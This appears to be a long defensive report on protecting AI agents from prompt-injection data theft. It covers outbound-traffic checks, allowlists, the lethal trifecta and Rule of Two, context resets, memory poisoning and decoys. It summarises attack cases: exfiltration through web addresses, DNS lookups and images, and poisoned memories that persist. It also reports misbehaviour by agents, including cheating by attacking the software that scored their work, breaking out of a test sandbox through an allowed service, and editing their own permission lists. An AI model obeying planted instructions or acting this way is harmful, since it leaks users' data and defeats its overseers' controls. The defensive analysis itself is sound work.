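Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numeric address through a name server. The name it looks up can itself contain data. A company's name server can log the lookup, but the log may not show which program made it. A sensor on the computer can supply that detail, as in Elastic's *Ollama DNS Query to Untrusted Domain*, a detection rule for Ollama, which runs models locally.

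The user's client and the tool runner need separate logging because their requests come from different machines under different identities. Analysts can start a search for the tool runner's traffic with the agent's service identity and its servers' addresses, and a search for the client's traffic with the employee's computer, the browser and the assistant's web address. According to trackr.live, the first visible request in SearchLeak came from the victim's browser, so a rule limited to back-end traffic would have missed it. Such a rule would also have missed the request in EchoLeak, which the chat window made when it loaded an image.

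Even together, the two logs can miss a request or part of one. If the assistant's supplier fetches pages from its own servers, the traffic never passes through the customer's proxy. Some gateways don't keep full web addresses or can't decrypt them, so the log shows the destination but not the data in the address.

### The checks in order

For comparison with step 5, consider a harmless call. Another employee asks the assistant to chart a supplier's promised delivery times. The assistant reads the supplier's email and the contract, then requests an image from an online charting service, which takes the chart's data as a long encoded string in the web address. trackr.live predicts that such services will cause the most false alarms.

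With a **destination allowlist**, the tool runner refuses any request to a destination that isn't on the list. It would refuse both the leak at step 5 and the chart. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) also recommends refusing internal addresses by default, so that a hijacked agent can't reach private systems. A blocklist is a poor substitute because somebody has to think of every bad entry. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a study of 1,709 lists of banned commands, in which 69% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

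An agent that researches the open web can't work from a short list of allowed sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that strict lists cause frequent warnings, which bring back the problem of people clicking without reading. OpenAI instead checks the exact address against public web addresses recorded by a separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations. The agent may automatically load any address the crawler has already seen. An address containing text from a confidential contract would almost certainly not be among them, and nor would the chart's address, so the user would get a warning or the agent would have to find another way.

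Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a researcher who reported the original ChatGPT leak in 2023, calls OpenAI's URL check a significant improvement. It also warns that small amounts of data can still leak and that the check protects only products whose developers remember to use it.

**First-seen domain.** Where the agent must browse freely, the company can flag any domain it hasn't seen before. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* rule already does this for AI tools on Macs. The rule excludes about a hundred domain patterns, but Elastic still rates its noise as medium. Elastic lists harmless causes of alerts, including suppliers changing their servers and developers trying new tools. Some of the exclusions cover shared hosting services, where the domain alone doesn't identify whose page the agent contacted. The rule's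 logic would flag both the leak and the first use of the charting service.

**Nested addresses.** Some services fetch another page on request, with that page's address contained in the service's own address. The check unpacks the outer address, repeatedly if necessary, and tests every destination it finds. It wouldn't flag either call here, since both go straight to their destinations.

Data-loss prevention software searches outgoing traffic for known patterns of sensitive data, such as card numbers, or for text from confidential files. It should catch the contract text at step 5. If it decodes the chart's address, it will flag that too, because the delivery times in it come from the contract.

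This check depends on recognising the data. Rahman and Kim's first filter looked for the exact secret, and it reduced the leak rate only from 56.7% to 50% when the attack disguised the secret. A better filter stopped every disguise they had prepared it for, but it stopped none of the leaks in a separate set they had kept back.

**Length and randomness.** Encoded data and passwords tend to look random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

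$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the value's characters that are character $i$. A value that repeats one letter scores zero, and a long random string scores high. Ordinary English scores about 4, so stolen prose may not stand out. trackr.live uses this measure only to strengthen an existing suspicion, because the data in SearchLeak was readable text and legitimate temporary links to cloud storage contain long random-looking strings. Elastic is more optimistic in *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity*, a rule that looks for encoding followed by a connection. Elastic states that legitimate AI tools rarely encode data before sending it, but the charting example contradicts this.

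**Volume.** Adding up the data sent to each destination over a session can reveal theft spread across many small requests. Step 5 passes this check because it sends 640 bytes only once. The chart passes too, but a dashboard that keeps refreshing its charts might not. trackr.live finds no setting that catches a patient attacker without also flagging normal repeated requests.

| Check | Contract leak at step 5 | Harmless chart |
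|---|---|---|
| Destination allowlist | Refused | Refused |
| First-seen domain | Flagged | Flagged on first use |
| Nested addresses | Passes | Passes |
| Sensitive data | Flagged | Flagged once decoded |
| Length and randomness | Long but readable | Long and random-looking |
| Volume | Passes | Passes |

The call to the charting service looks at least as suspicious as the theft. Approving the service would end the false alarms, but it would also mean sending contract data to another company, so someone responsible for that data should decide whether to approve it.

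trackr.live advises logging without blocking at first, for long enough to include unusual work such as quarterly jobs, and building the allowlist from what the agent really contacts. After that, the company has to choose which checks block and which only flag. A flag raised from yesterday's proxy log can help an investigator, but the contract has already gone. The tool runner can hold a request before sending it, so the allowlist belongs there, while noisy checks such as volume are better suited to alerts.

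### What the agent has already read

The session rule looks at earlier steps as well as the request. It applies Willison's "lethal trifecta" by treating an outbound call as high-risk once the session contains both private data and untrusted text. In its simplest form, the software keeps two markers for each session. Marker $u$ changes from 0 to 1 when text from an outsider enters the context, and marker $p$ does the same for private data. Neither goes back to 0 while that text could still affect the agent. The software then holds an outbound call when

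$$u = 1, \quad p = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad d \notin D$$

where $d$ is the call's destination and $D$ is the set of destinations approved for private data.

In the office example, $u$ becomes 1 when the assistant opens the supplier's message at step 2, and $p$ becomes 1 when it reads the contract at step 4. So the rule holds the call at step 5. It also holds the chart request, because that session includes an outsider's email and a contract.

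Under a stricter reading, both markers would be set at step 1, because outsiders write the subject lines in an inbox and the inbox is private. For an assistant that handles mail, the strict rule would then apply to nearly every session and amount to an allowlist. The company can avoid this by marking only files above a set confidentiality level, but then the rule won't protect ordinary email.

Tracking individual pieces of data is more precise. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), a system developed mainly at Google and Google DeepMind, does this for agents that run commands on a computer. It first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records which files the command reads and writes, and holds its network requests. If a command copies a sensitive file into a report, *Tether* treats the report as sensitive too. It could therefore allow an agent to upload the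 report before the copy but block the identical command afterwards. If the policy forbids any part of what a command did, *Tether* discards the command's file changes and network requests.

Sistla and colleagues tested one policy on two sets of coding tasks, with 344 attack sessions and 1,590 harmless ones in total. Among the sessions *Tether* could fully track, it blocked every attack and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless sessions in one set and 5% in the other. The block rate excludes attacks that passed through systems it couldn't trace, such as databases, and attacks that broke no rule about data flow. The office assistant would benefit less because it has to read the contract to do its job, and once a model has read something, *Tether* has to treat anything the model writes as possibly containing it.

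### Silent Egress

In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay compared several of these checks on one test bed. They built an agent around Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and ran everything locally with synthetic secrets. The agent automatically loaded any page the user mentioned, and the user always asked for a summary. The page contained an instruction to send a secret from the agent's context to a collection server, whose request log showed whether the attack had worked.

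The experiment put the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. It ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and the agent contacted the collection server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked harmless, so a monitor that read only the answers would have missed nearly all of them.

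Asking for the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. Averaged across the combinations, the agent contacted the server in 99% of the whole-secret runs and 77% of the split ones. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 96.7% of the whole-secret runs and 26.3% of the split ones.

Lan and colleagues report 15.8% for the split runs over the first three requests combined. That can't be right, because by their definition a run that counts for the first request also counts for the first three. They also define a measure of how often all the pieces arrived but report no result for it, so it's unclear how often the attacker got the complete secret.

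They then tested defences on the simplest attack, with 30 runs for each condition.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent contacted the collection server |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| System prompt forbidding instructions from web pages | 66.7% |
| Labels marking web text as untrusted | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 0% |
| Redirect detection | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% |
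| All defences together | 0% |

The zeros are less informative than they look. Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's domain that was plainly not on the allowlist, so the allowlist was bound to block it. They tested the redirect detector on an attack with no redirects, and the detector's list of suspicious words included one that appears in their example attack address.

The results for the two content filters are harder to explain. With the entropy filter on, the agent never tried to send anything in 30 runs, though it tried in every run without the filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how the model would know about a filter that examines its requests only after it makes them. The example key printed in *Silent Egress* scores about 3.85 bits per character, below the filter's threshold of 4, so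 the filter would have let it through and something else probably stopped the attempts.

The reported false-positive rate of zero comes from 120 control runs with harmless pages. The agent never contacted the attacker's server in these runs, which shows that the planted text caused the leaks. But no control task required an outbound call, so the runs don't measure how often a monitor would flag legitimate traffic.

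The 88% figure applies to one small model with the secret in plain view and almost no instructions to protect it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions favoured the attacker, and they tested only web requests, not name lookups. Rahman and Kim found no leaks in 48 trials on the ChatGPT product, using attacks that had worked up to 100% of the time on a model accessed directly. The contrast between prompts and allowlists is more likely than the 88% figure to carry over to other systems, because an allowlist works even if the model ignores its instructions.

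### Alerting on outcomes

Elastic argues against exempting agents from security alerts, as companies often do with approved software to reduce noise. It recommends alerting on important outcomes, such as a process collecting passwords or access keys, unusual use of those credentials, or a connection to an unusual destination, whichever program causes them. Analysts can silence routine events, such as repeated software installations on a build machine, while keeping the alerts for credentials and unusual destinations.

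An outcome rule suits agents because a hijacked agent is still the approved program. An exemption for the office assistant would cover everything it does, including the request at step 5. Like a permission check, an outcome rule works regardless of what the attacker wrote, and even when there is no attacker.

Elastic sells the monitoring product that runs these rules. Its main evidence is a mapping of the rules to public accounts of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, and a replay with mock data. Elastic says it does not claim complete coverage, and it gives no detection rate or false-alarm count. The mapping shows that rules exist for several stages of such an attack, which is much weaker evidence than detecting an attack would be.

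### When the destination is permitted

The weakest part of the argument for guarding the boundary is the assumption that a permitted destination is safe. Many services that a company has good reason to allow will store what anyone sends them or pass it on to another site. Willison has collected demonstrations from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers got data out of products from Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and Superhuman through destinations those products allowed. In the Salesforce case, a permitted domain's registration had lapsed, so allowlists need regular review.

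trackr.live recommends approving a specific resource that the company controls, such as its own storage folder, instead of the whole hosting service. It also advises refusing permitted services that will fetch any address a caller supplies, and inspecting the data sent to trusted destinations as well. These measures make the allowlist longer and harder to maintain, and they bring back the content checks that the allowlist was supposed to make unnecessary.

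Limiting an agent to existing addresses has a similar weakness. Anthropic lets Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user typed or that came from certain earlier results. Willison praised the design, but in July 2026 he described a researcher's way around it. Anthropic has since narrowed the rule.

A permitted service can also extend what the agent can reach. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws this lesson from the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents reached the internet by taking over the one service their test environment allowed. People writing an allowlist usually ask what data could leave through each entry, and GitLab recommends also asking what the agent could reach if it controlled the service. It advises restricting the service's own outbound connections, blocking functions the agent never needs, and watching for unusual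 behaviour. A service that only supplies software packages has regular traffic, so long connections or large outgoing transfers should stand out.

There is little research on these controls. Rashidi classified 39 papers on the security of coding agents' execution, and only one was mainly about controlling outbound network traffic.

Agents can do some kinds of harm without making an outbound call. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, recorded agents trying to cheat by attacking the software that scored their work. Every attempt stayed on the machine where the agent was running, and the paper calls control of outbound traffic "necessary but not sufficient". An office agent with permission to delete files or change payment details could likewise do serious damage without sending anything out.

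## Limiting what an agent can reach and how long it keeps context

Removing a capability is more reliable than watching for its misuse. If the office assistant has no web tool, the leak at step 5 can't happen, however persuasive the email is. Removing a capability can also prevent harm within the company, since an attacker can't use the assistant to delete files if it has no way to delete them.

Alerts come after an agent has acted, and some actions can't be undone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval for each reply limits what the agent can send, but doesn't change the fact that it has read a sensitive record. OpenAI suggests judging a deployment by the most serious outcome the agent can cause before it needs another independent decision.

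Attackers can also keep trying, since sending another email takes little effort. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The contestants could see the whole conversation, which an outsider usually can't. But even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

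The best evidence for relying on detection comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose "auto mode" vets commands so the user doesn't have to approve each one. As Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a company that Anthropic commissioned made 720 injection attempts against auto mode, and none succeeded. In a separate test of 1,053 paid developers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands.

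Zero successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so they weren't independent. Willison wants outside confirmation and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose instructions look like ordinary set-up. The results are a good reason to prefer auto mode to a tired human reviewer, but they don't justify giving an agent access it doesn't need.

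### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that removing any one part of the trifecta (private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out) prevents data theft. In his example, an attacker emails an assistant and asks it to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them.

The office assistant has all three, and only its web tool could be removed without making the assistant useless. Willison also considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to restrict.

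OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available on ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, sets fixed limits on outbound requests, but planted text can still distort an answer. OpenAI's security chief recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk, because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison infers that the default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

The trifecta describes theft, so it doesn't cover an agent that an attacker tricks into paying a false invoice. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) does. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

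- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting a fresh context must have supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or from another reliable check. Meta works through the options for an imaginary email agent, and the same options apply to the office assistant.

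| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It sees mail only from colleagues and known suppliers | The poisoned message never enters the context | New suppliers get no answer |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It has no access to the mailbox or files | There is nothing to steal | It can't do its job |
| External communication and changes | The employee approves each web request | The request at step 5 waits for a decision | Checking a supplier's website takes longer |

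The first option fails if the attacker has taken over a known supplier's account. The last relies on the employee to refuse the leak, and the 13.6% refusal rate suggests that many would approve it. Removing the web tool would be safer.

The rule also depends on what counts as a sensitive system. An agent that reads public comments and can post from the company's social media account may have no access to secrets, but an attacker could still use it to publish something damaging. The designer would have to treat the account itself as sensitive.

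Splitting a job between sessions can preserve more of the assistant's usefulness. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends having one session write a research plan, a second carry it out using only web searches, and a third use the results, with a person reading each file before it is passed on. In the office, one session could read the mail and contract and write down which supplier's delivery terms to check. Another, with no access to company data, could then look them up. The note between them is the weak point because the first session wrote it with the attacker's text in its context. A fixed form with a supplier number and a choice of questions would leave less room for stolen text than a free paragraph.

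Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session. An agent can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. Planted text stays in the context but can no longer make the agent send anything out. This order is awkward for the office assistant, which reads its private mail to learn which websites to visit.

### Where fixed limits can go

Besides checks on tool calls and web requests, Christodorescu and colleagues discuss fixed (deterministic) limits on the agent's plan. One system they describe, CaMeL, derives the plan's steps from the user's trusted request and uses a special interpreter to stop untrusted text from changing them. If the office assistant's plan were to open the supplier's email, find the contract and report any differences, text in the email couldn't add a web request.

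The email could still influence the details. If the plan included visiting the supplier's website, the attacker might supply the address. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model acting on outside data can pass poisoned arguments to its tools even when it ignores every planted instruction.

Fixed plans are also restrictive. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares CaMeL with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to screen for injections. These are its results for GPT-4o mini, a small, older model.

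| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 70% |
| PromptArmor | 12.5% | 75% |
| CaMeL | 5% | 32.5% |

CaMeL stopped more attacks than the detector but completed fewer than half as many tasks. Many companies would reject that tradeoff for an office assistant, though it might suit an agent that makes payments.

Fixed limits are hard to apply to agents because models are unreliable, tasks change and clicks are uninformative. Christodorescu and colleagues add that agents are supposed to take some instructions from what they read. Tool documentation, for example, is useful only if it changes an agent's behaviour.

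Web browsers face a similar problem when they run code from untrusted websites. They manage it because they usually know which address each script came from and can confine the script. An agent has no equally reliable way to trace an instruction to its source, or to limit the instruction's influence once the model has read it.

Limits can also fail when they restrict a capability without removing it. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran `ping` without asking, and the DNS lookup that `ping` triggers can carry a stolen key. Amp, another coding agent, could edit its own settings file, so planted text could lead it to add commands to the list it was allowed to run automatically.

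### What expires and what remains

Context expiration limits how long planted text can influence an agent. However, an agent keeps information in several places, so clearing one may leave copies in another.

| What expires | What this achieves | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Live context | The model stops receiving earlier messages and tool results | Summaries, notes and files based on them |
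| Summary of a compressed context | Planted claims in the summary disappear | Copies in long-term memory |
| Long-term memory | Old entries stop entering new sessions | Newer entries that repeat them |
| Cached files | The agent can't reread a saved page or attachment | The original email or web page |
| Credentials | The agent or a thief loses access | Planted text and data already taken |

Compressing a context, unlike expiring it, can preserve text that an attacker planted. A model selects what to keep in the summary, and an attacker can influence that selection. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that repeat a false claim across several inputs so that it looks important. When the agents condensed their history into long-term memory, the claim survived in 45.10% of cases on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and 85.17% on another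 agent, HERMES. An attacker can also make the planted text long enough to trigger the compression.

OpenAI warns that ending an agent's task may not cancel an access token already issued to another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. It advises companies to expire temporary authority when a task ends and to review any lasting effects.

### When to clear the context

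Clearing the context after a set time is the simplest policy. It helps when an employee leaves a session open overnight, but half an hour is plenty of time for an agent to complete an attack. Clearing the context after a set number of steps gives tighter control.

Clearing an agent's context after each task limits how far an attack can spread. If the office assistant treats every email as a separate task, the poisoned message can't affect how it handles the next one. The message can still lead the assistant to the contract and then to the attacker's server, because both steps happen within one task. Someone also has to decide where a task ends, and an instruction like "deal with anything about suppliers" could count as one task or thirty.

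The strictest policy is to clear the context whenever untrusted text enters it. Applied literally, this would wipe the office assistant's context at step 1, because outsiders write the subject lines. A workable version uses a separate, short-lived context to read the email and return only fixed fields, such as the supplier's number and the type of request. The software then discards that context, so the outsider's sentences never enter the main one. This works better for routine questions about delivery terms than for a complaint that needs a careful reply.

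*AgentSentry* (2026) proposes removing harmful influence from the context instead of resetting the context, so that the agent can keep working. This preserves more of the task, but the software still has to solve the problem of detecting that influence.

### A reset in a 200-step session

Suppose an agent works for 200 steps and reads a poisoned text at step 20. Without a reset, the text remains in the context for the other 180 steps. If the software clears the context after every 25 steps, only steps 21 to 25 are exposed. In general, for a session of $N$ steps with a reset after every $k$, a text read at step $s$ remains for

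$$E = \min\left(N,\; k\left\lceil \frac{s}{k} \right\rceil\right) - s$$

later steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that gives $25 - 20 = 5$.

Step 20 is a favourable example because a reset follows soon after. A text read at step 26 would stay in context for 24 more steps. If the text is equally likely to arrive at any step, the average exposure is 12 steps with resets and 99.5 without, so resets reduce it by a factor of about eight.

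Less exposure doesn't necessarily mean fewer successful attacks. The office attack needs only three steps after the assistant opens the email, so an assistant that opens it at step 20 could finish leaking the contract at step 23. With a reset every 25 steps, the attack has enough time if the assistant opens the email in any of the first 22 steps of a block, or 88% of the steps. Resets work much better against attacks that depend on something valuable appearing later in the session.

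Now suppose the agent saves a note from the poisoned text to long-term memory at step 22, and the software loads saved notes into every new context. The reset after step 25 removes the original text, but the software reloads the note, which stays in context for the other 175 steps. The total exposure is again 180 steps, and the next session also starts with the note.

### Evidence on memory poisoning

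Christodorescu and colleagues describe SpAIware, a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let a document or website plant instructions in the assistant's saved memories. The app would then keep sending the user's conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the addresses of invisible images.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted text affects later sessions. Their agent started every session with a fresh context, to which the software added relevant entries from memory. They poisoned one tool result in the first session and let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks, so the planted text could affect later sessions only through memory. The experiment is therefore a good test of what survives when an agent's context is reset after each task.

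The main comparison tested GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems on 93 task sequences. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. After Yang and colleagues tuned the text for each system, the range rose to 30.1%–71.0%.

How a system retrieves memories made a large difference. With untuned text, four of the five systems stored the poison in nearly every run, but the share of later sessions that retrieved it ranged from 33% to 90%. One system, Graphiti, sometimes stored the planted text word for word but then returned only short facts that omitted it. If later blocks of the 200-step session retrieved the note at the same rates, it would bring total exposure back to between 63 and 162 steps.

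Deleting old memories may not be enough, because agents can copy poisoned content into new ones. In the A-MEM system, under a tuned attack, 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned content retrieved at least one later copy. An age limit would remove the original first and leave the newer copies. *MemSecBench* (2026) also lists repairs that fail to remove the malicious meaning or that delete useful memories along with it.

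Poisoned memory doesn't always lose its effect over time. In longer sequences, it affected later tasks less often under four of the memory systems, but under Letta the rate stayed at about 15% after more than 30 sessions. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack never affected a later task under Letta, but it still worked at least once in 12.9% to 45.2% of runs under the others.

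Dash and colleagues tested 3,240 attacks, all using GPT-OSS-120B. The attacks wrote a malicious entry to memory 34.25% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. Once written, the entry affected a later session in 17.40% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.70% on HERMES. HERMES loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent requests a search. Many of the tests supplied the malicious text directly instead of having the agent fetch it, so the rates in ordinary use could differ.

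Filters designed for prompt injection missed many of these attacks. The best caught 67.67% of them while flagging 1% of harmless examples. It caught only 42.50% of the attacks that contained no obvious instruction, such as a false statement of company policy. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about the user up to 99.8% of the time on GPT-5.5. Such memories can go unused until a relevant conversation comes up.

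### Has anyone tested expiration?

No published experiment appears to have cleared an agent's live context on a schedule and measured how many attacks this prevents. The arithmetic above shows only how long the text remains. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) concludes that resetting a session can't remove the risk by itself when poisoned memory survives, which agrees with the *MemoryDojo* results.

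*Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) comes closest to testing limits on retention, using 1,118 memory entries, 409 of them poisoned. An agent with constant access to its whole history had the highest attack success rate, and the poison persisted throughout. Organising the memory as a tree nearly eliminated this persistence, even without scoring which entries to keep. The improvement therefore seems to come largely from restricting what the agent sees at each step, and the test provides little evidence about deleting entries after a set time.

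*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) includes a defence that gradually discards old memories. But in the paper's test with GPT-4o mini, an earlier filter rejected all 23 candidate entries, leaving nothing to discard. Only two of the 23 were poison queries that the filter explicitly blocked, so it may also have rejected useful memories.

A direct test would be to run the same attacks and tasks at several reset intervals, with and without long-term memory, and count the successful attacks and completed tasks.

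### What expiration costs

A reset erases the agent's progress along with the attacker's text. The office assistant may forget which messages it has answered, which contract it has checked and what the employee asked it to avoid. To preserve this information, the surrounding software can keep a short record of the original request, the message numbers and the completed actions. If the model writes the record instead, the attacker's text can get into it.

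Suppose the agent needs five steps after each reset to repeat the work it lost. With a reset every 25 steps, 200 steps of useful work would take 245 steps in total. With a reset every 10 steps, the same work would take 390 steps, and the three-step office attack would still have enough time in 70% of cases. Very frequent resets are therefore an inefficient way to stop a short attack, and removing the web tool would work better.

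Poisoned text can also re-enter the context when the assistant repeats work. If the context no longer shows that the assistant has dealt with the supplier's email, it may open the email again. The software should record which messages the assistant has finished with and withhold suspicious ones.

Some of these drawbacks may be smaller than they look. *Agentic AI and Security* notes that models work better when their context isn't too big, and many developers already divide long jobs into stages for that reason. Resetting the context between stages would discard less of what the agent still needs.

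Logs have to outlast the agent's context, because if a leak occurs at step 180, an investigator needs to trace it to the text from step 20, which the context no longer contains. For an agent with long-term memory, the log should record the source of every saved entry and which entries each later session loaded. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists tracing poisoned entries and restoring an earlier state among the tasks of recovery. To restore a version from before the poisoned entry, the company also needs dated copies of the memory, kept where the agent can't change them.

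## Honeytokens and decoys

A honeytoken is a decoy credential, record or file with no legitimate use, so any use of it raises an alert. A honeypot applies the same idea to a whole server or service. Security teams have used both against human intruders for decades.

The main advantage of decoys is that their alerts need very little interpretation. If someone tries to log in with a password that the company never issued, an analyst can immediately start finding out who did it and where they got the password. An anomaly detector's score of 0.87 for one of the office assistant's web requests is harder to act on, because the analyst has to know how the assistant normally behaves before deciding whether to worry. Decoys can also catch actions that permission checks allow. If the office assistant opened a fake contract in the supplier folder, the file store would permit it, but the company would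 get an alert.

### What raises the alert

According to *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating decoys, Spitzner's original definition of honeytokens covered fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. For agents, a company can also add fake tools. Some decoys may trigger an alert before data leaves the company, and others afterwards.

| Decoy | Event that raises the alert | Before or after data leaves |
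|---|---|---|
| Credential, such as a fake access key | Someone tries to log in with it | Before, if a hijacked agent tries it first; after, if an outsider steals it and tries it later |
| Document, such as a fake contract | The file store records that someone opened it | Before |
| Document that loads a hidden web address | The address receives a request | After, if a thief opens the stolen copy elsewhere |
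| Database row, such as a fake customer | A query returns the row | Before |
| Tool that does nothing | The agent calls it | Before that call can do harm, though earlier calls may have leaked data |
| Marked string, a unique sequence of characters placed in a file | An outbound filter finds it in a request | Before, if the filter holds requests; after, if it only reads logs |

Like other content checks, a filter for marked strings can fail if the agent rewords or encodes the text.

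An early alert is of little use if nobody acts on it in time. The office assistant could send the contract seconds after opening it, so software would have to suspend the session automatically. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested such a response on a small cloud system. When a client logged in to a decoy service, the alert led a gateway to block that client. The gateway refused the client's next attempt to export records within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single measurement on a system with very little traffic.

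### The chance of contact

Suppose an exploited agent finds 20 files that seem to contain credentials, 3 of which are decoys, and opens 5 at random. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 files from 20, and 6,188 of them avoid every decoy. The probability of touching at least one is therefore

$$1 - \frac{\binom{17}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = 1 - \frac{6188}{15504} \approx 60\%$$

If 3 of 20 files are decoys, an agent that opens one file at random has a 15% chance of touching a decoy, and an agent that opens five has a 60% chance. Raising the chance with five openings to 90% would take 7 decoys. A legitimate agent that opened files at random would be just as likely to touch a decoy, so decoys are useful only where ordinary work doesn't go.

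A real attacker doesn't choose at random. If the planted email names a supplier, the assistant will go straight to that supplier's contract. An agent that already has a way to reach its goal also has no reason to explore. In Ghifiardi's first test, a small model attacked a mock records service with a real leaked key and several decoys elsewhere. In both sessions with decoys, the model found the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy.

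Ghifiardi then replaced the leak with a decoy key. Another small model used the decoy in 19 of 20 sessions, and the gateway blocked it each time. The agent's instructions had told it where to look, so this result shows how well a decoy works when the attacker is almost certain to find it. Removing the leak without adding a decoy also prevented all the exports in another 20 sessions. The decoy therefore added no measurable protection, but it let the gateway identify and cut off the attacker.

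### Cloak, Honey, Trap

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) studies decoys for hostile agents, which an attacker runs and sends into someone else's network. A defender can freely confuse or sabotage such an agent, but decoys for a company's own agent must still let it do its job.

The paper describes 15 techniques for planting misleading text in files, web pages and other places an agent might read. Some hide valuable systems and others waste the agent's time. Only two belong to the "honey" group, which is meant to reveal the agent. One of these adds invisible characters to a decoy web address. A person who types the visible address requests one page, while a model that reads the hidden characters requests another, so the defender can tell that an LLM was involved.

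Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested three published attack agents (PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal) with four models from 2024. They wrote 249 misleading texts and put each in 17 kinds of location, for 4,233 test items. The average success rate ranged from 55% to 68%, depending on the model. For most techniques, however, success meant only that the false information got into the agent's notes. An agent can note a decoy password without trying it, and this would not trigger an alert.

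The paper also tested PentestGPT with GPT-4o on 11 practice machines from hacking contests, three times with planted text and three times without. The agent never broke into a defended machine, which the paper reports as a 100% success rate for the defence, but it also failed to break into four of the machines when they were undefended. The paper attributes the failures on defended machines largely to false leads that cluttered the agent's notes, so the 100% figure is not a detection rate.

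Warning the attacking agent about the techniques reduced their success rate from 84% to 1%, but the agent then treated 94% of harmless items as traps, which made it almost useless for hacking. Using a vote among several detectors gave the attacker a better balance: the defence succeeded 14% of the time, and the agent rejected 25% of harmless items. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that, at that 14% rate, an agent encountering ten traps would fall for at least one 78% of the time. This assumes that the traps are independent, but an agent that recognises one fake password will probably recognise others like it.

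Suspicion slows people down too. *Rouxii* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 130 professional security testers. Those told that decoys might be present made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys.

### Models that recognise the bait

More recent models often recognise a decoy and attack it anyway. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study in which Prinos, Brush and Denton showed 21 models the kind of information an attacker gathers about a target and recorded what each model chose to exploit. The models attacked decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human testers in an earlier study. When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked the trap 73% of the time.

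Recognition made little difference across models either. Claude Opus 4.8 named a trap in 98% of its reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick in only 10%, yet they picked decoys at similar rates, 73% and 68% of the time. The decoys also failed to draw models away from real weaknesses, which the models identified more often than the humans did. The white paper therefore recommends decoys for raising alerts and advises against relying on them to protect real systems. These models were choosing targets from text and risked nothing by picking a decoy, so models may pick decoys less often in a live attack.

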